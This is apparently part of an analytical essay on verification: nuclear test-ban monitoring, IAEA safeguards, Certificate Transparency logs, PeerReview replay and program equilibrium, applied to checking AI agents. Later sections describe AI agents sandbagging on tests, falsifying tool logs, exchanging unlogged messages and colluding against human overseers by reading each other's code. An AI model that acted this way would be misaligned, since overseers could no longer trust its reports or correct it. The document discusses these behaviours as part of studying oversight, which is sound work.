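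The signal also did not determine the size of the alleged bomb. Yeaw estimated a nuclear explosion of 10 tonnes, assuming solid contact with hard rock, according to an AFP article on SpaceWar. Decoupling in rock can reduce the apparent yield by a factor of 20 to 40, according to a 2012 report by the US National Academies of Sciences that Liang cites. At those factors, a bomb of 200 to 400 tonnes could have produced the same signal.

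DiNanno's speech also included claims that seismic data could not support. For example, he said, without presenting evidence, that the Chinese army hid its tests because it knew they broke China's commitments. CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* examined satellite photographs and could not determine whether the test took place. China denied the test and called the accusation a pretext for American testing. Yeaw complained that China had refused to allow seismic stations as close to Lop Nur as the United States allows near its Nevada site, according to AP's *US sheds light on its allegation of Chinese nuclear test*.

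### What the test ban can't yet use

Robert Floyd explained to the Conference on Disarmament that the treaty's negotiators meant the sensors to work alongside its other provisions: confidence-building measures, formal requests for clarification, and on-site inspections (*Statement from Dr. Robert Floyd*, 2026). These provisions will take effect only once 44 named states have ratified the treaty. Nine have not, including China and the United States. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Governments have built most of the sensor network, but they can't use the treaty's procedure for resolving doubtful signals.

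If the treaty were in force, a member could ask for inspectors to search up to 1,000 square kilometres around a suspicious event. At least 30 of the 51 members of an executive council would have to approve. Inspectors would look for gases such as argon-37, which forms when an underground nuclear explosion irradiates the surrounding rock and has a half-life of 35 days. The United States publicly named the date of the alleged test more than five and a half years afterwards. By then, nearly sixty half-lives had passed, and essentially all the argon-37 from such a test would have decayed. Inspectors might still find longer-lived debris by drilling, but only if they drilled in the right place.

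Analysts can re-examine stored seismic data with better methods. In *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, the seismologist Ivan Kitov (2026) searched three days of the network's data for signals that resembled those of past events around Lop Nur. He found 30 candidate events, whereas the official bulletin listed only one. Most fell within working hours, which suggests mining and other industry. Analysts still needed to review the candidates, and Kitov did not identify any of them as a nuclear test.

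Kitov also estimates that the bulletin for this region is complete only down to about magnitude 4. Weaker events may be missing even if nobody has withheld or altered any data. Keeping the raw recordings lets analysts add some of these events later, but it can't make up for missing sensors.

The United States has continued to look for evidence outside the network. In September 2026 it set off conventional explosives underground to improve its detection of small nuclear tests (The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment* (2026)). *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) describes the experiment as an imitation of a decoupled test. *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reports that the United States was also pressing China for reciprocal visits to nuclear sites by October. Such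 visits would let each side inspect places that the shared sensors can't monitor.

### Accounting for uranium and plutonium

The IAEA works more like a financial auditor. Almost every country without nuclear weapons has promised not to acquire them and to declare all its nuclear material. Plant operators keep accounts of their uranium and plutonium, governments report the figures to the agency, and inspectors compare the reports with the operators' books and with their own measurements. The inspected state therefore writes much of the record, but it can't alter the agency's copy.

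For each plant, inspectors periodically calculate a material balance:

opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock = material unaccounted for

Suppose a small plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 800 kg, ships 780 kg and ends the year with 517 kg. It should have 520 kg, so 3 kg are unaccounted for. The gap may be only measurement error, because nobody can weigh and analyse plutonium perfectly. If the combined measurement error has a standard deviation of 2 kg, a plant that has lost or diverted nothing will still show a shortfall of at least 3 kg about once in fifteen years.

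If inspectors investigate any shortfall above 3.3 kg, they will wrongly suspect an honest plant about one year in twenty. The agency assumes a country might make a bomb from 8 kg of plutonium. If that much were removed from this plant, inspectors would investigate about 99% of the time.

This doesn't work in a very large plant. If a plant handles 8,000 kg a year with an error of 1%, the standard deviation is 80 kg. If inspectors accept the same rate of false alarms, removing 8 kg raises the chance of an investigation only from 5% to about 6%. Large discrepancies have occurred. In 2003, Japan announced that its reprocessing plant at Tokai had recovered about 206 kg less plutonium over 25 years than officials had calculated. They attributed most of the difference to waste, radioactive decay and errors in the original estimates.

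Inspectors therefore also use seals and cameras. They measure the contents of a container once, close it with a seal that nobody can open without leaving traces, and point a camera at the storage room. If the seal is intact at the next visit and the footage shows nothing suspicious, they can rely on the old measurement. The agency calls this continuity of knowledge, an unbroken chain of evidence from the last measurement to the present. If a seal breaks or a camera fails, inspectors may have to measure everything again, which they can do only if the material is still there and the country lets them in.

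The agency's detailed records are confidential, partly because they could reveal commercial and military secrets. Other governments mostly see its conclusions, which it reports to its 35-country Board of Governors. They can't reanalyse the underlying measurements as Kitov and NORSAR did with seismic data. Confidentiality protects the inspected countries, but others have to trust the agency's judgement.

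### What Iraq left out of its declarations

In the 1980s, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency regularly visited Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear centre near Baghdad, to check the uranium fuel for its research reactors. Their records were accurate, and after the Gulf War of 1991 the agency accounted for the declared fuel. But the inspections had missed a large secret weapons programme. With new powers from the UN Security Council, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been trying to enrich uranium with electromagnets at several undeclared plants. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, in undeclared buildings that routine inspections did not cover.

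Material that never enters the accounts doesn't create a discrepancy in them. More precise scales or better seals would have improved the record of Iraq's reactor fuel without revealing its enrichment plants. Outside custody made that record hard to falsify but couldn't ensure it was complete, because inspectors depended on Iraq to tell them what to inspect. An outside body that collected logs from AI agents would have the same problem with unregistered agents or unregistered copies of agents.

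The agency's members responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, which a country can add to its existing agreement. A country that does so has to declare much more, including uranium mines, research on making nuclear fuel, factories that build centrifuges (the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium), and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can visit more places at 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours if they are already at the site. They can also wipe surfaces with cloths and test the cloths for microscopic traces of uranium or plutonium.

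All this makes undeclared activity easier to find, because a country that leaves a plant off its list must also explain any other evidence of it, such as uranium missing from a mine, unusual imports, or particles of enriched uranium on a door handle. The agency combines these clues with satellite images before it concludes that a country has no undeclared material, but it still can't be certain. More than 140 countries have the protocol in force, but joining is voluntary, so a government planning a secret programme can refuse to sign.

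### Iran after the cameras

Iran signed the protocol in 2003 but never ratified it. From 2016 it applied the protocol under an agreement with six powers that also let inspectors keep cameras in Iran's centrifuge workshops. The United States left that agreement in 2018. In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the protocol. The agency's cameras in the workshops continued to run for a time, but Iran kept the recordings and promised to hand them over if the United States lifted its sanctions.

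In June 2022 Iran had 27 of the International Atomic Energy Agency's cameras removed. The agency later concluded that it had lost continuity of knowledge about Iran's production of centrifuges and could not restore it. If inspectors knew of 1,000 centrifuges when they last had footage, and Iran later showed them 3,000, they could count the 3,000 but couldn't rule out that Iran had built 4,000 and hidden the rest. They would have to rely on Iran's own production records for the period without footage, and could check those only indirectly, for example against purchases of special steel.

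Inspectors continued to measure Iran's declared uranium until June 2025, when Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. The IAEA estimated that Iran then had about 440 kg enriched to 60%, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. Iran has not let inspectors return to any of the bombed sites, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), an article on the agency's confidential report of 13 November. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan (2026) reports that the agency has no information on the state of the enriched uranium.

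In its November report, the agency expresses increasing concern about another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Iran added the plant to the record by declaring it on 12 June 2025, the day before the bombing began, but has never let inspectors visit and check it. The agency doesn't know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to The Jerusalem Post's *UN nuclear watchdog raises alarm over uninspected Iran uranium enrichment plant*.

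If inspectors returned and found 400 of the 440 kg, the missing 40 kg might be under rubble, or Iran might have moved it. With further enrichment, 40 kg is almost enough for one bomb. Inspectors would have a reliable figure for the opening stock, but nobody outside Iran would know what had been added or removed since. Iran could move this uranium by truck in a night, so records of it become unreliable much faster than lists of missile silos.

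Iran says it can't discuss monitoring while it is under threat of attack (AP's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026)). It also says it will resume its obligations once conditions allow. Whatever Iran's motives, a verified list of the surviving uranium could show an attacker where to strike. Other governments have refused inspectors because of the same kind of risk.

### Votes and sanctions

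The IAEA's inspectors can report a violation, but its Board of Governors decides whether to find a country in breach. On 12 June 2025 the board voted 19 to three, with 11 abstentions, to find Iran in breach of its obligations. Russia and China voted against. Israel began attacking Iran the next day, without authorisation from the board or the Security Council. When Britain, France and Germany triggered the return of UN sanctions on Iran that September, Russia and China refused to recognise them. The agency's record informed these decisions, but countries still disagreed about them.

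North Korea's case was easier because it had announced its test. In October 2006 the Security Council imposed sanctions within five days, but North Korea tested five more times. China could veto Security Council sanctions against itself even if inspectors proved that it had tested a bomb. Many other governments are reluctant to take sides. Mukhatzhanova and Alvira expected the Non-Aligned countries, a large group outside the main military alliances, to refuse to criticise China on the basis of American claims.

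The United States has threatened to respond with tests of its own. In October 2025 President Trump ordered a return to nuclear testing "on an equal basis", and Yeaw later cited China and Russia as the standard for comparison. AP reports that the energy secretary said the American tests would not include nuclear explosions. If the United States did resume explosive testing, it would be breaking the test ban to punish an alleged violation of it.

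## Public logs that make tampering visible

The companies that vouch for the identity of websites now publish what they do in logs that anyone can read, whereas the International Atomic Energy Agency keeps its detailed records confidential. Some of these companies run logs themselves, so they keep records on their competitors. Readers can use cryptography to detect changes to old entries, so they don't have to trust a log's operator completely.

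When a browser connects to a bank's website, it has to check that the machine at the other end belongs to the bank. The website presents a certificate, a signed statement that a particular public key belongs to a particular domain name, such as example.com. Organisations called certificate authorities check who controls a domain and sign these statements. Browsers come with a list of authorities whose signatures they accept. Since an authority on the list can generally issue a certificate for any website, one careless or hacked authority puts all websites at risk.

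### A false certificate missing from its issuer's records

In June 2011 an intruder broke into the network of DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority. *Black Tulip* (2012), the final report by Fox-IT, the security company that investigated the breach, dates the first false certificate to 10 July. DigiNotar noticed the breach nine days later, revoked the false certificates it could find, and believed by the end of July it had contained the problem. But it had missed a certificate for Google's websites. For weeks somebody used it to impersonate Google and intercept traffic from about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all in Iran.

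The certificate was discovered in late August, when an Iranian user posted on a Google forum about a warning from Chrome. Chrome could detect the problem because it had a built-in list of the keys that Google's own sites used. It had no such list for most other websites, so a false certificate for one of them might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

The certificate's serial number did not appear in DigiNotar's records, according to *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach “Operation Black Tulip”* (Prins, 2011), so the company could not have found the certificate by reading them more carefully. The intruder had compromised all eight servers that managed certificates. DigiNotar generally kept its log files on the same servers, and investigators found that someone had tampered with the logs, so even logs without suspicious entries could not be trusted. Fox-IT identified 531 false certificates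 but could not rule out others.

All major browsers had removed DigiNotar from their lists by 2 September, according to Virus Bulletin's *Iranians spied on using rogue DigiNotar certificates* (2011). The Dutch government, which used DigiNotar for most of its websites, had to find other suppliers. Browser makers could therefore punish DigiNotar severely without a public record, but only after a lucky discovery.

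### From a hash to a proof

Engineers at Google responded with Certificate Transparency, a system of public, append-only logs of certificates. Append-only means that an operator can add entries, but readers can detect it if the operator changes or removes any. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, explains how this works.

A hash function turns data of any length into a short string, typically 32 bytes long. The same data always produce the same hash, and changing a single letter produces a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different inputs with the same hash, so a hash can identify data the way a fingerprint identifies a person.

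A Merkle tree combines the hashes of many entries into one. Suppose a log contains eight certificates, with hashes h1 to h8. The operator hashes them in pairs, hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one hash is left:

- h12, h34, h56 and h78 each combine two certificates' hashes
- h1234 combines h12 and h34, and h5678 combines h56 and h78
- the root combines h1234 and h5678

Changing any certificate would change the root. The operator periodically publishes a signed tree head, which gives the root and the number of entries. This commits the operator to the exact contents of the log at that size.

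An inclusion proof shows that a certificate is in the log. To prove that the third certificate is there, the operator supplies h4, h12 and h5678. The reader hashes the certificate to get h3, combines it with h4 to get h34, combines that with h12 to get h1234, and combines that with h5678 to get a root. If this root matches the signed one, the certificate is in the log. The proof needs three hashes because the tree has three levels above the entries. Doubling the number of entries adds only one hash, so a log of about a million entries needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

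A consistency proof shows that a newer version of the log still contains everything in an older one. Suppose a reader saved the signed tree head when the log had six entries, and its root combined h1234 and h56. The operator now supplies h1234, h56 and h78. The reader checks that the first two hashes produce the old root and that all three produce the new one. If they do, the first six entries are unchanged. If the operator had replaced the third certificate, it could not find three hashes that pass both checks.

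A certificate authority usually submits a certificate to several logs before a website uses it. Each log returns a signed receipt, which commits the log to publishing the certificate, and browsers that enforce the system reject certificates without enough receipts. Website owners can run programs called monitors, or pay someone else to run them. Monitors download every new entry and look for certificates the owner never asked for. This lets owners find out about false certificates, but it doesn't stop an authority from issuing them.

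### Two versions of one log

These proofs don't protect against equivocation, in which an operator shows different versions of the log to different readers. An operator helping an attacker impersonate a bank could build one tree that contains the false certificate and another that doesn't, then show the first to the victims and the second to the bank. Both versions would have valid signatures and proofs. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and conclude that readers still have to treat each log as a trusted third party.

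Readers can catch an operator that shows them different versions of the log by comparing what they were shown. Two signed tree heads with the same number of entries but different roots prove that the operator misbehaved, and its signature makes this hard to deny. To avoid being caught, the operator must permanently prevent the two groups of readers from comparing their versions, because no consistency proof can connect them. But these comparisons can reduce users' privacy somewhat, since a browser that reports which certificates it has seen also reveals which websites its user visited.

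Independent witnesses can do the comparing instead. A witness signs a new tree head only if it is consistent with the last one the witness signed, and readers accept only tree heads with enough witness signatures. Suppose there are five witnesses and readers require three signatures. The operator then needs six signatures to get two versions accepted, so one corrupt witness that signs both would be enough. If readers require four signatures, at least three witnesses would have to sign both versions, but the log would stop working whenever two witnesses were offline.

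### How the logs exposed Symantec

In 2015 Google discovered that Symantec, a large certificate authority, had issued a certificate for google.com without permission. Symantec audited itself and reported 23 unauthorised test certificates, affecting five organisations. *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (Sleevi, 2015) reports that Google then found several more in a few minutes using only the public logs. A second audit by Symantec found another 164 certificates for 76 domains, and 2,458 for domains that nobody had registered.

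The logs were incomplete then because Symantec did not have to log most of its ordinary certificates. Google responded by requiring it to log all of them from June 2016. In January 2017 Andrew Ayer, the founder of a certificate-management company, found 108 more improper certificates in the logs, according to TechTarget's *Certificate Transparency snags Symantec CA for improper certs*. Some were for example.com, whose owner had not authorised them.

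Tom's Hardware's *Google To Distrust Symantec Certificates* reports that Google's investigation grew from 127 certificates to 30,000. Most of the increase came from questioning Symantec. A log entry shows that an authority issued a certificate, but not whether it checked the applicant properly. Symantec had let several other organisations issue certificates without enough oversight, and Google's *Chrome’s Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017) adds that Symantec had known about security problems at these organisations for some time.

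Google and other browser makers agreed to phase out trust in Symantec's certificates. In April 2018 Chrome stopped accepting those issued before June 2016, when full logging became compulsory, and in October it rejected almost all the rest. Mozilla's *CA/Symantec Issues* shows that Firefox followed a similar timetable. Symantec sold its certificate business to DigiCert, a competitor.

Browsers stopped trusting DigiNotar within days but gave Symantec's customers more than a year to find replacements. Removing Symantec immediately would have disrupted far more websites that had done nothing wrong. A sanction that hurts many bystanders is harder to impose quickly, which gives large offenders some protection.

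### Browser makers as enforcers

Competitors and independent researchers can all inspect the logs, but the parties do not check each other as equals. Browser makers decide which authorities and logs their browsers trust, and an authority that browsers reject loses most of its business. The authorities have no comparable way to punish a browser maker. Enforcement power is also uneven among browser makers, since Mozilla recognises the logs on a list that Google's Chromium project maintains.

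Shared evidence may still have helped these companies act together. In 2015 Google sent its findings on Symantec to the other organisations that maintain lists of trusted authorities, so that they could check the findings for themselves. If only one browser had rejected Symantec, users might have blamed the browser for broken websites and switched to another.

The same concentrated power has made the record more complete. Since 1 June 2026, DigiCert has logged every public website certificate, including test certificates, and customers can no longer opt out, because Chrome's policy now requires this. Honest mistakes can also lead to rejection. IdenTrust's *CT Logging Mistakes* describes a customer who got a browser error after IdenTrust, a certificate authority, made logging errors.

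### When the logs fail

In *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* (2021), Ayer describes the failure of a log called Yeti 2022. The root his monitor calculated from the log's first 65,569,149 entries did not match the signed tree head. A single bit in one entry's hash had flipped, probably because of a hardware fault or a cosmic ray. The operator had already signed the wrong root and could not produce a certificate to match it, so the log could not be repaired. The check is sensitive enough to detect a one-bit change, but it doesn't show whether the cause was an accident or deliberate tampering.

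Ayer's *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures* counts 23 failures from 2016 to 2025, of which 16 were fatal to the log. Four logs published inconsistent tree heads, the telltale sign of equivocation, but all four did so by mistake. In one case, the operator had reused a log's secret key for a test log. Six other logs failed because they never published certificates for which they had issued receipts.

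Older logs issue a receipt before adding the certificate, so they can lose the certificate in between. Let's Encrypt (2025), a certificate authority that also runs logs, describes a newer design that adds the certificate before issuing the receipt. Operators are moving to this design, but they can still make mistakes. In January 2026 one operator shut down a log while Chrome still listed it as usable, as Ayer pointed out in the discussion thread *Sunsetting Tuscolo2025h2*.

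These failures rarely affect web users, because no certificate relies on a single log. Firefox requires receipts from two different operators for certificates valid for up to 180 days, and from three logs for longer ones. This redundancy also means that an attacker would need help from more than one operator to hide a certificate from its victim.

### Machines that replay each other's logs

*PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) comes closer to mutual checking, because it describes a system in which the machines in a network check and exclude each other. Each machine keeps a log of every message it sends or receives. The log is a hash chain, in which the hash of each entry also covers the hash of the previous one, so changing any old entry would change the latest hash. Checking an old entry against the latest hash requires working through every entry in between. A Merkle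 tree would avoid this, but PeerReview's checkers read the whole log anyway.

When agent A sends agent B a message, A attaches a signed hash of its log with that message included. B's acknowledgement contains a signed hash of B's log. Each now has proof that the other recorded the exchange, so neither can leave it out without detection.

Suppose B has 10 units of storage to lend. A asks for 8 units, C asks for 5, and B grants both requests. Each sees a proper reply, and B could try to hide that it overpromised by keeping a different log for each. But A and C both pass B's signed hashes to a few other machines that act as B's witnesses. The witnesses then ask B for a single log that matches all the hashes. If B can't produce one, it has equivocated. If it can, the log shows that B promised 13 units when it had only 10.

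To find offences of this kind, a witness runs its own copy of the program that B should be running, feeds in the messages from B's log, and compares the results with what B sent. Any difference is evidence that other machines can verify. The program provides a common standard for judging B, which the two buyers in Hadfield and Weingast's model lacked when judging the seller.

PeerReview offers two guarantees. First, if a machine breaks the rules in a way that affects a correct machine, all correct machines will eventually have proof against the offender or an accomplice, or will suspect one of them permanently. Correct machines will also suspect any machine that never acknowledges their messages. Second, a correct machine never faces valid proof of misconduct and can always clear itself of suspicion by responding.

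Haeberlen and colleagues tested the system on a network for streaming video, in which each machine has to pass on part of what it receives. A machine that refused to forward anything was exposed, and the others stopped sending it video. Another machine forwarded data only when its witnesses challenged it. It still received most of the video on time, but had to send more data than if it had cooperated from the start.

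These guarantees depend on several assumptions. The program must be deterministic, so that the same inputs always produce the same outputs. Each machine needs an identity that it can't swap for a new one, and messages must eventually arrive. A faulty machine must also have at least one honest witness. Otherwise it may escape detection, although honest machines still can't be convicted.

The checking uses a lot of bandwidth and computing power. In an email system with five witnesses per machine, average network traffic rose from 18.0 to 80.5 kilobits per second. When file servers had two witnesses each, they could handle only about a third as many requests, because each server also had to replay the work of two others. Machines can put off some of this work until quiet periods.

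The overhead also grows with the size of the network. If a tenth of the machines may be faulty, a network of 10,000 needs 1,000 witnesses per machine to guarantee that each machine has an honest witness. Haeberlen and colleagues estimated that, with the broadband connections of the time, the email system could support only about 130 machines under this guarantee. Their formula requires only ten witnesses per machine if a one-in-a-million chance that some machine has only faulty witnesses is acceptable. With randomised checks as well, the system could grow beyond 10,000 machines.

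This saving depends on faulty machines being a minority, which may not hold if most agents in a network are copies of one AI model. Witnesses also need a reason to do the work, and *FullReview* (Diarra, Ben Mokhtar and colleagues, 2014) describes a later system for networks whose members are selfish.

### Why replay is harder for AI agents

An AI agent's actions often involve random choices, so the same inputs can produce different outputs. Even when the randomness is fixed, outputs can differ because a server that processes several requests together may round its calculations slightly differently. Du and Chen explain in *Audita* (2026) that exact replay requires fixed model weights (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour), reproducible surroundings, and a server that runs one replay at a time. For models that a company hosts on its own servers, outsiders can usually get only statistical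 evidence. If a witness replays a decision 100 times and gets the recorded action twice, the agent may have made an unusual choice, or its operator may have secretly used a different model.

A witness also needs the agent's program and internal state. For a leading AI model, that would mean giving rivals its weights, which are among its developer's most valuable secrets. Haeberlen and colleagues recommend leaving sensitive parts of a system out of PeerReview, but it is hard to see how witnesses could replay an agent without its model.

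Even a perfect replay would not show whether an agent had behaved well. Suppose agent A deletes agent B's files, and a witness runs an identical copy of A on the same inputs. The copy deletes the files too, so A passes the test, which confirms only that A ran the declared model. For ordinary software, the program can serve as the standard of correct conduct, but an AI model's weights determine what it does without defining what it should do. Haeberlen and colleagues recognise a version of this problem in ordinary software. If the rules of a storage network let members contribute nothing, PeerReview can't expose those who do so, even if the designers wanted everyone to contribute. Witnesses would therefore need a common standard of acceptable conduct, separate from the program.

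### Acts that nobody logged

None of these logs can prove that an act missing from the log never happened. A Merkle tree gives a short proof that a certificate is in a log, but Certificate Transparency has no similarly short proof that a certificate is absent. A bank that wants to confirm a certificate is absent has to search every entry, and even then it learns nothing about certificates that nobody submitted. In PeerReview, two faulty machines can exchange messages without recording them. Haeberlen and colleagues consider this mostly harmless as long as no honest machine is affected. That may be too optimistic for AI agents, which could use such messages to plan an attack.

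Honest record-keepers leave gaps too. In April 2026 a certificate authority called Certainly overloaded its internal logging system during a test, leaving 5,868 certificates missing some or all of their expected audit entries. It discovered the gap during its annual audit.

Hashing cannot detect a record that was false from the start. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied the software that runs an AI agent's tools and also records what the agent did. They added a hash chain to one such program and made it falsify its records in 28 runs, by leaving out the model's reply or inventing a sentence. The hash chain passed verification every time, because it showed only that nobody had changed the record afterwards. In a separate test, they compared agents' records with a second log kept outside the program. The comparison revealed 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on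 84 unaltered records. PeerReview has a similar advantage because the other party to each message holds its own evidence.

A false certificate works only if a browser accepts it, and browsers that enforce Certificate Transparency reject certificates that lack a receipt from a public log. The same rule could apply to any action by an AI agent that needs another party's cooperation. For example, a bank could refuse payment requests that lack such a receipt. But the rule wouldn't stop an agent from deleting another agent's files if it already had access to them, because it wouldn't need to show anyone a receipt.

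## Agents that can read each other's code

Mutual checking relies on past conduct because an agent usually can't see what another agent is about to do. Agents that are computer programs may be an exception. If agent A could read agent B's program and work out that B will cooperate, A wouldn't need to know how B had treated others. Researchers have studied this possibility since the 1980s. Reading code is the strongest alternative to shared records because it could work between strangers who meet only once.

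### Cooperating with an exact copy

In *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004), each player submits a program that chooses whether to cooperate or cheat. The program can read the other player's code before choosing. Two programs form a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different one.

Suppose two players meet once. As before, both earn 1 if they cooperate and 0 if they cheat, while a player who cheats a cooperator earns 1.5 and the victim loses 0.5. Both submit this program:

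*If the other program is identical to this one, cooperate. Otherwise, cheat.*

The texts match, so both programs cooperate and each player earns 1. A player who submits anything else faces a program that cheats, and can earn at most 0. Cheating no longer benefits a player, because switching to it changes the text that the other program reads.

Tennenholtz extends this method to any number of players and to any outcome they can reach by choosing independently, as long as each player gets at least what the others can't prevent it from getting. Some of these outcomes are unequal. For example, one player might cooperate only 60% of the time while the other always cooperates, which earns the first 1.2 and the second 0.4. The second player accepts this because any other program would earn it at most 0.

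The exact-copy program is also fragile. In the podcast interview *49 - Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026), the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld points out that an extra space would break it, as would writing "if the programs differ, cheat; otherwise, cooperate", which means the same thing. Two people who had the same idea independently would probably write slightly different programs, which would cheat each other. Looser comparisons are easy to fool. Oesterheld recalls an early tournament in which many programs searched their opponents' text for particular words, and he thinks the winner contained those words but cheated anyway.

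### Proofs and simulations

A more robust program would respond to what its opponent does, regardless of how the opponent's code is written. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), Mihaly Barasz and colleagues propose a program that searches for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. The program cooperates if it finds a proof and cheats otherwise. No opponent can exploit it as long as its system of logic proves only true statements.

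When two of these programs meet, the outcome is less obvious, because each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, resolves the circularity. If a system can prove that "if this statement is provable, then it is true", the theorem implies that the system can prove the statement itself. Here the statement is "both programs cooperate". It can be proved from the programs' code that if this statement has a proof, both programs will find it and cooperate. By Löb's theorem, the statement therefore has a proof, so both programs cooperate. Andrew Critch later showed that this still works when the programs only search for proofs up to a certain length, provided the limit is high enough.

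The programs also have to search for the right proof. If a program cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will cheat, two copies of it will prove that both cheat, and then cheat, even though this rule sounds friendlier. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) proves that this program also cooperates with the more suspicious one, which cheats it.

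*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) uses simulation instead of proof. Its program cooperates outright with a small probability, say 5%, and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the result. Without that chance of cooperating outright, two such programs would simulate each other forever. With it, the chain of simulations continues for 20 programs on average, until one cooperates outright. Every program further up the chain copies that choice, so both players cooperate. A program that always cheats would meet cooperation only 5% of the time and earn 0.075 on average instead of 1.

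*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) shows that, with suitable settings, this program and several proof-based ones all cooperate with each other. Designers who use these programs therefore don't have to agree on one in advance. The exact-copy program doesn't cooperate with any of them.

*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) describes two problems with simulation among three players. If each program simulates both of the others, every simulation starts 1.9 more on average, and the number usually grows without limit. Simulating only one opponent, chosen at random, avoids this, but then A may see B cheat without knowing whether B was punishing C. A record that lists only each player's own actions leaves the same doubt.

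Cooper and colleagues solve both problems by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers. The programs use it to agree on the length of an imaginary repeated game, work out what everyone would do in each round, and respond to that history. They can then sustain any outcome that gives every player more than the minimum the others could force on it. Without shared random numbers, programs that rely on simulation can't reach all of these outcomes. The group therefore still needs some common information, although it doesn't have to be about anyone's past.

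### Commitments that depend on each other

A program is one kind of commitment device, a mechanism that binds an agent to a future course of action in a way others can rely on. Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010) prove in *A commitment folk theorem* that, for any two-player game, there is a set of devices that lets the players sustain every feasible outcome in which each gets at least what it could secure on its own. The devices are voluntary, so either player can decline to commit and play the original game. Patient players who meet repeatedly can sustain much the same outcomes by threatening later punishment, but commitment devices require only one meeting.

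In one example, a divorcing couple can each hire a tough lawyer, who is always aggressive, or a flexible one, who cooperates only with another flexible lawyer. If both hire flexible lawyers, neither spouse gains by switching to a tough one, because the other side's lawyer would turn aggressive too.

Each commitment device has to respond to the other device, not to the action that device finally produces. Otherwise the commitments may contradict each other, as when two shops each promise to undercut the other's final price by $50.

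Kalai and colleagues describe their devices as mathematical constructs and leave open whether they would be natural in real life. The lawyers in the example know each other's type, but a real lawyer would probably learn this from the other's record of conduct in earlier cases. Agents that read each other's code can do without such a record only if they can learn as much from the code as they would from experience.

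### From a program's text to its behavior

Agents can rely on reading each other's code only if the code an agent shows is the code it runs, that code stays unchanged, and readers can predict from it what the agent will do.

Tennenholtz's model guarantees the first condition because both programs run on a shared computer, but AI agents usually run on machines that their operators control. The blog Bayesian Investor, which considers whether powerful AIs might read each other's code and merge their goals, notes that an AI might deceive others about the code it is running.

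Suppose each player can replace its program with one that behaves differently but looks the same to its opponent. Duclaux and colleagues prove that, if players don't randomise, the only stable outcomes are then those of the original game, so in a single prisoner's dilemma both players cheat. Testing has the same weakness. If B knows A only from A's answers to 100 test questions, A's designer can write a program that behaves well on those questions and cheats everywhere else. Tests deter such cheating only if A can't tell them apart from real dealings.

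The second condition is hard to meet for any agent that works for months. Its behavior depends on its model weights, instructions, tools and stored memory, all of which can change. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn that an accurate conclusion about an AI system may become misleading within days or weeks.

Large neural networks are hard to predict even if nothing changes. Cooper and colleagues note that proving anything about the output of such a network may be difficult or impossible, and Oesterheld told Filan that he shares this doubt about proof-based programs. Filan replied that the proofs may stand for well-founded beliefs, but it is uncertain whether anything like Löb's theorem holds for beliefs. Simulation requires a working copy of the other agent, but not an understanding of its network. The copy must also not detect that it is in a simulation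 and behave differently as a result.

Experiments have had mixed results in using access to a model's network to detect hidden abilities. At the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), one team trained some models to underperform on tests and others as decoys, and a second team tried to tell them apart. The institute studied ten detection methods. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* reports that changing the prompts did not reliably bring out hidden abilities. Retraining the models on a single correct demonstration did so consistently, but it sometimes improved honest models too, which led to false alarms.

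An investigator with enough access can therefore learn things about a model that don't show in its ordinary answers. But retraining requires much more access than rivals would normally give each other. These models also hid their abilities because researchers had trained them to. Finding a hidden ability is also different from predicting whether an agent will cheat its next partner.

Partial knowledge may still be useful. In simulated prisoner's dilemmas, Duclaux and colleagues gave programs varying amounts of information about their opponents. With more information, programs could sustain more cooperation, and more cooperation emerged as the more successful programs became more common. The researchers treat this as a warning, because their cooperating programs represent AI agents that collude against human overseers. If two agents are supposed to report each other's violations and each is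 tempted to do so, cooperating means that both keep quiet. Agents that could read each other's code might find this easier to arrange, and mutual checking would then stop protecting people.

### How a machine can prove what it is running

Attestation is evidence, usually signed by hardware, of which program a machine is running. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works in a secure enclave, a protected environment that encrypts its memory. Even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read that memory.

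The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a private signing key from them. The manufacturer also publishes certificates vouching for the matching public keys. When the enclave starts, each layer of software hashes the next one before handing over control, from the firmware up to the application. Suppose B wants to check what A is running:

1. B sends a new random number, so that A can't answer with an old report.
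2. A's chip signs a report containing that number and the hashes of A's software.
3. B checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the hashes with those of the software it expects.

The report also includes a new public key whose private half exists only inside the enclave. B can use this key to set up an encrypted connection, and then knows it is dealing with the software it checked and not another program on the same machine.

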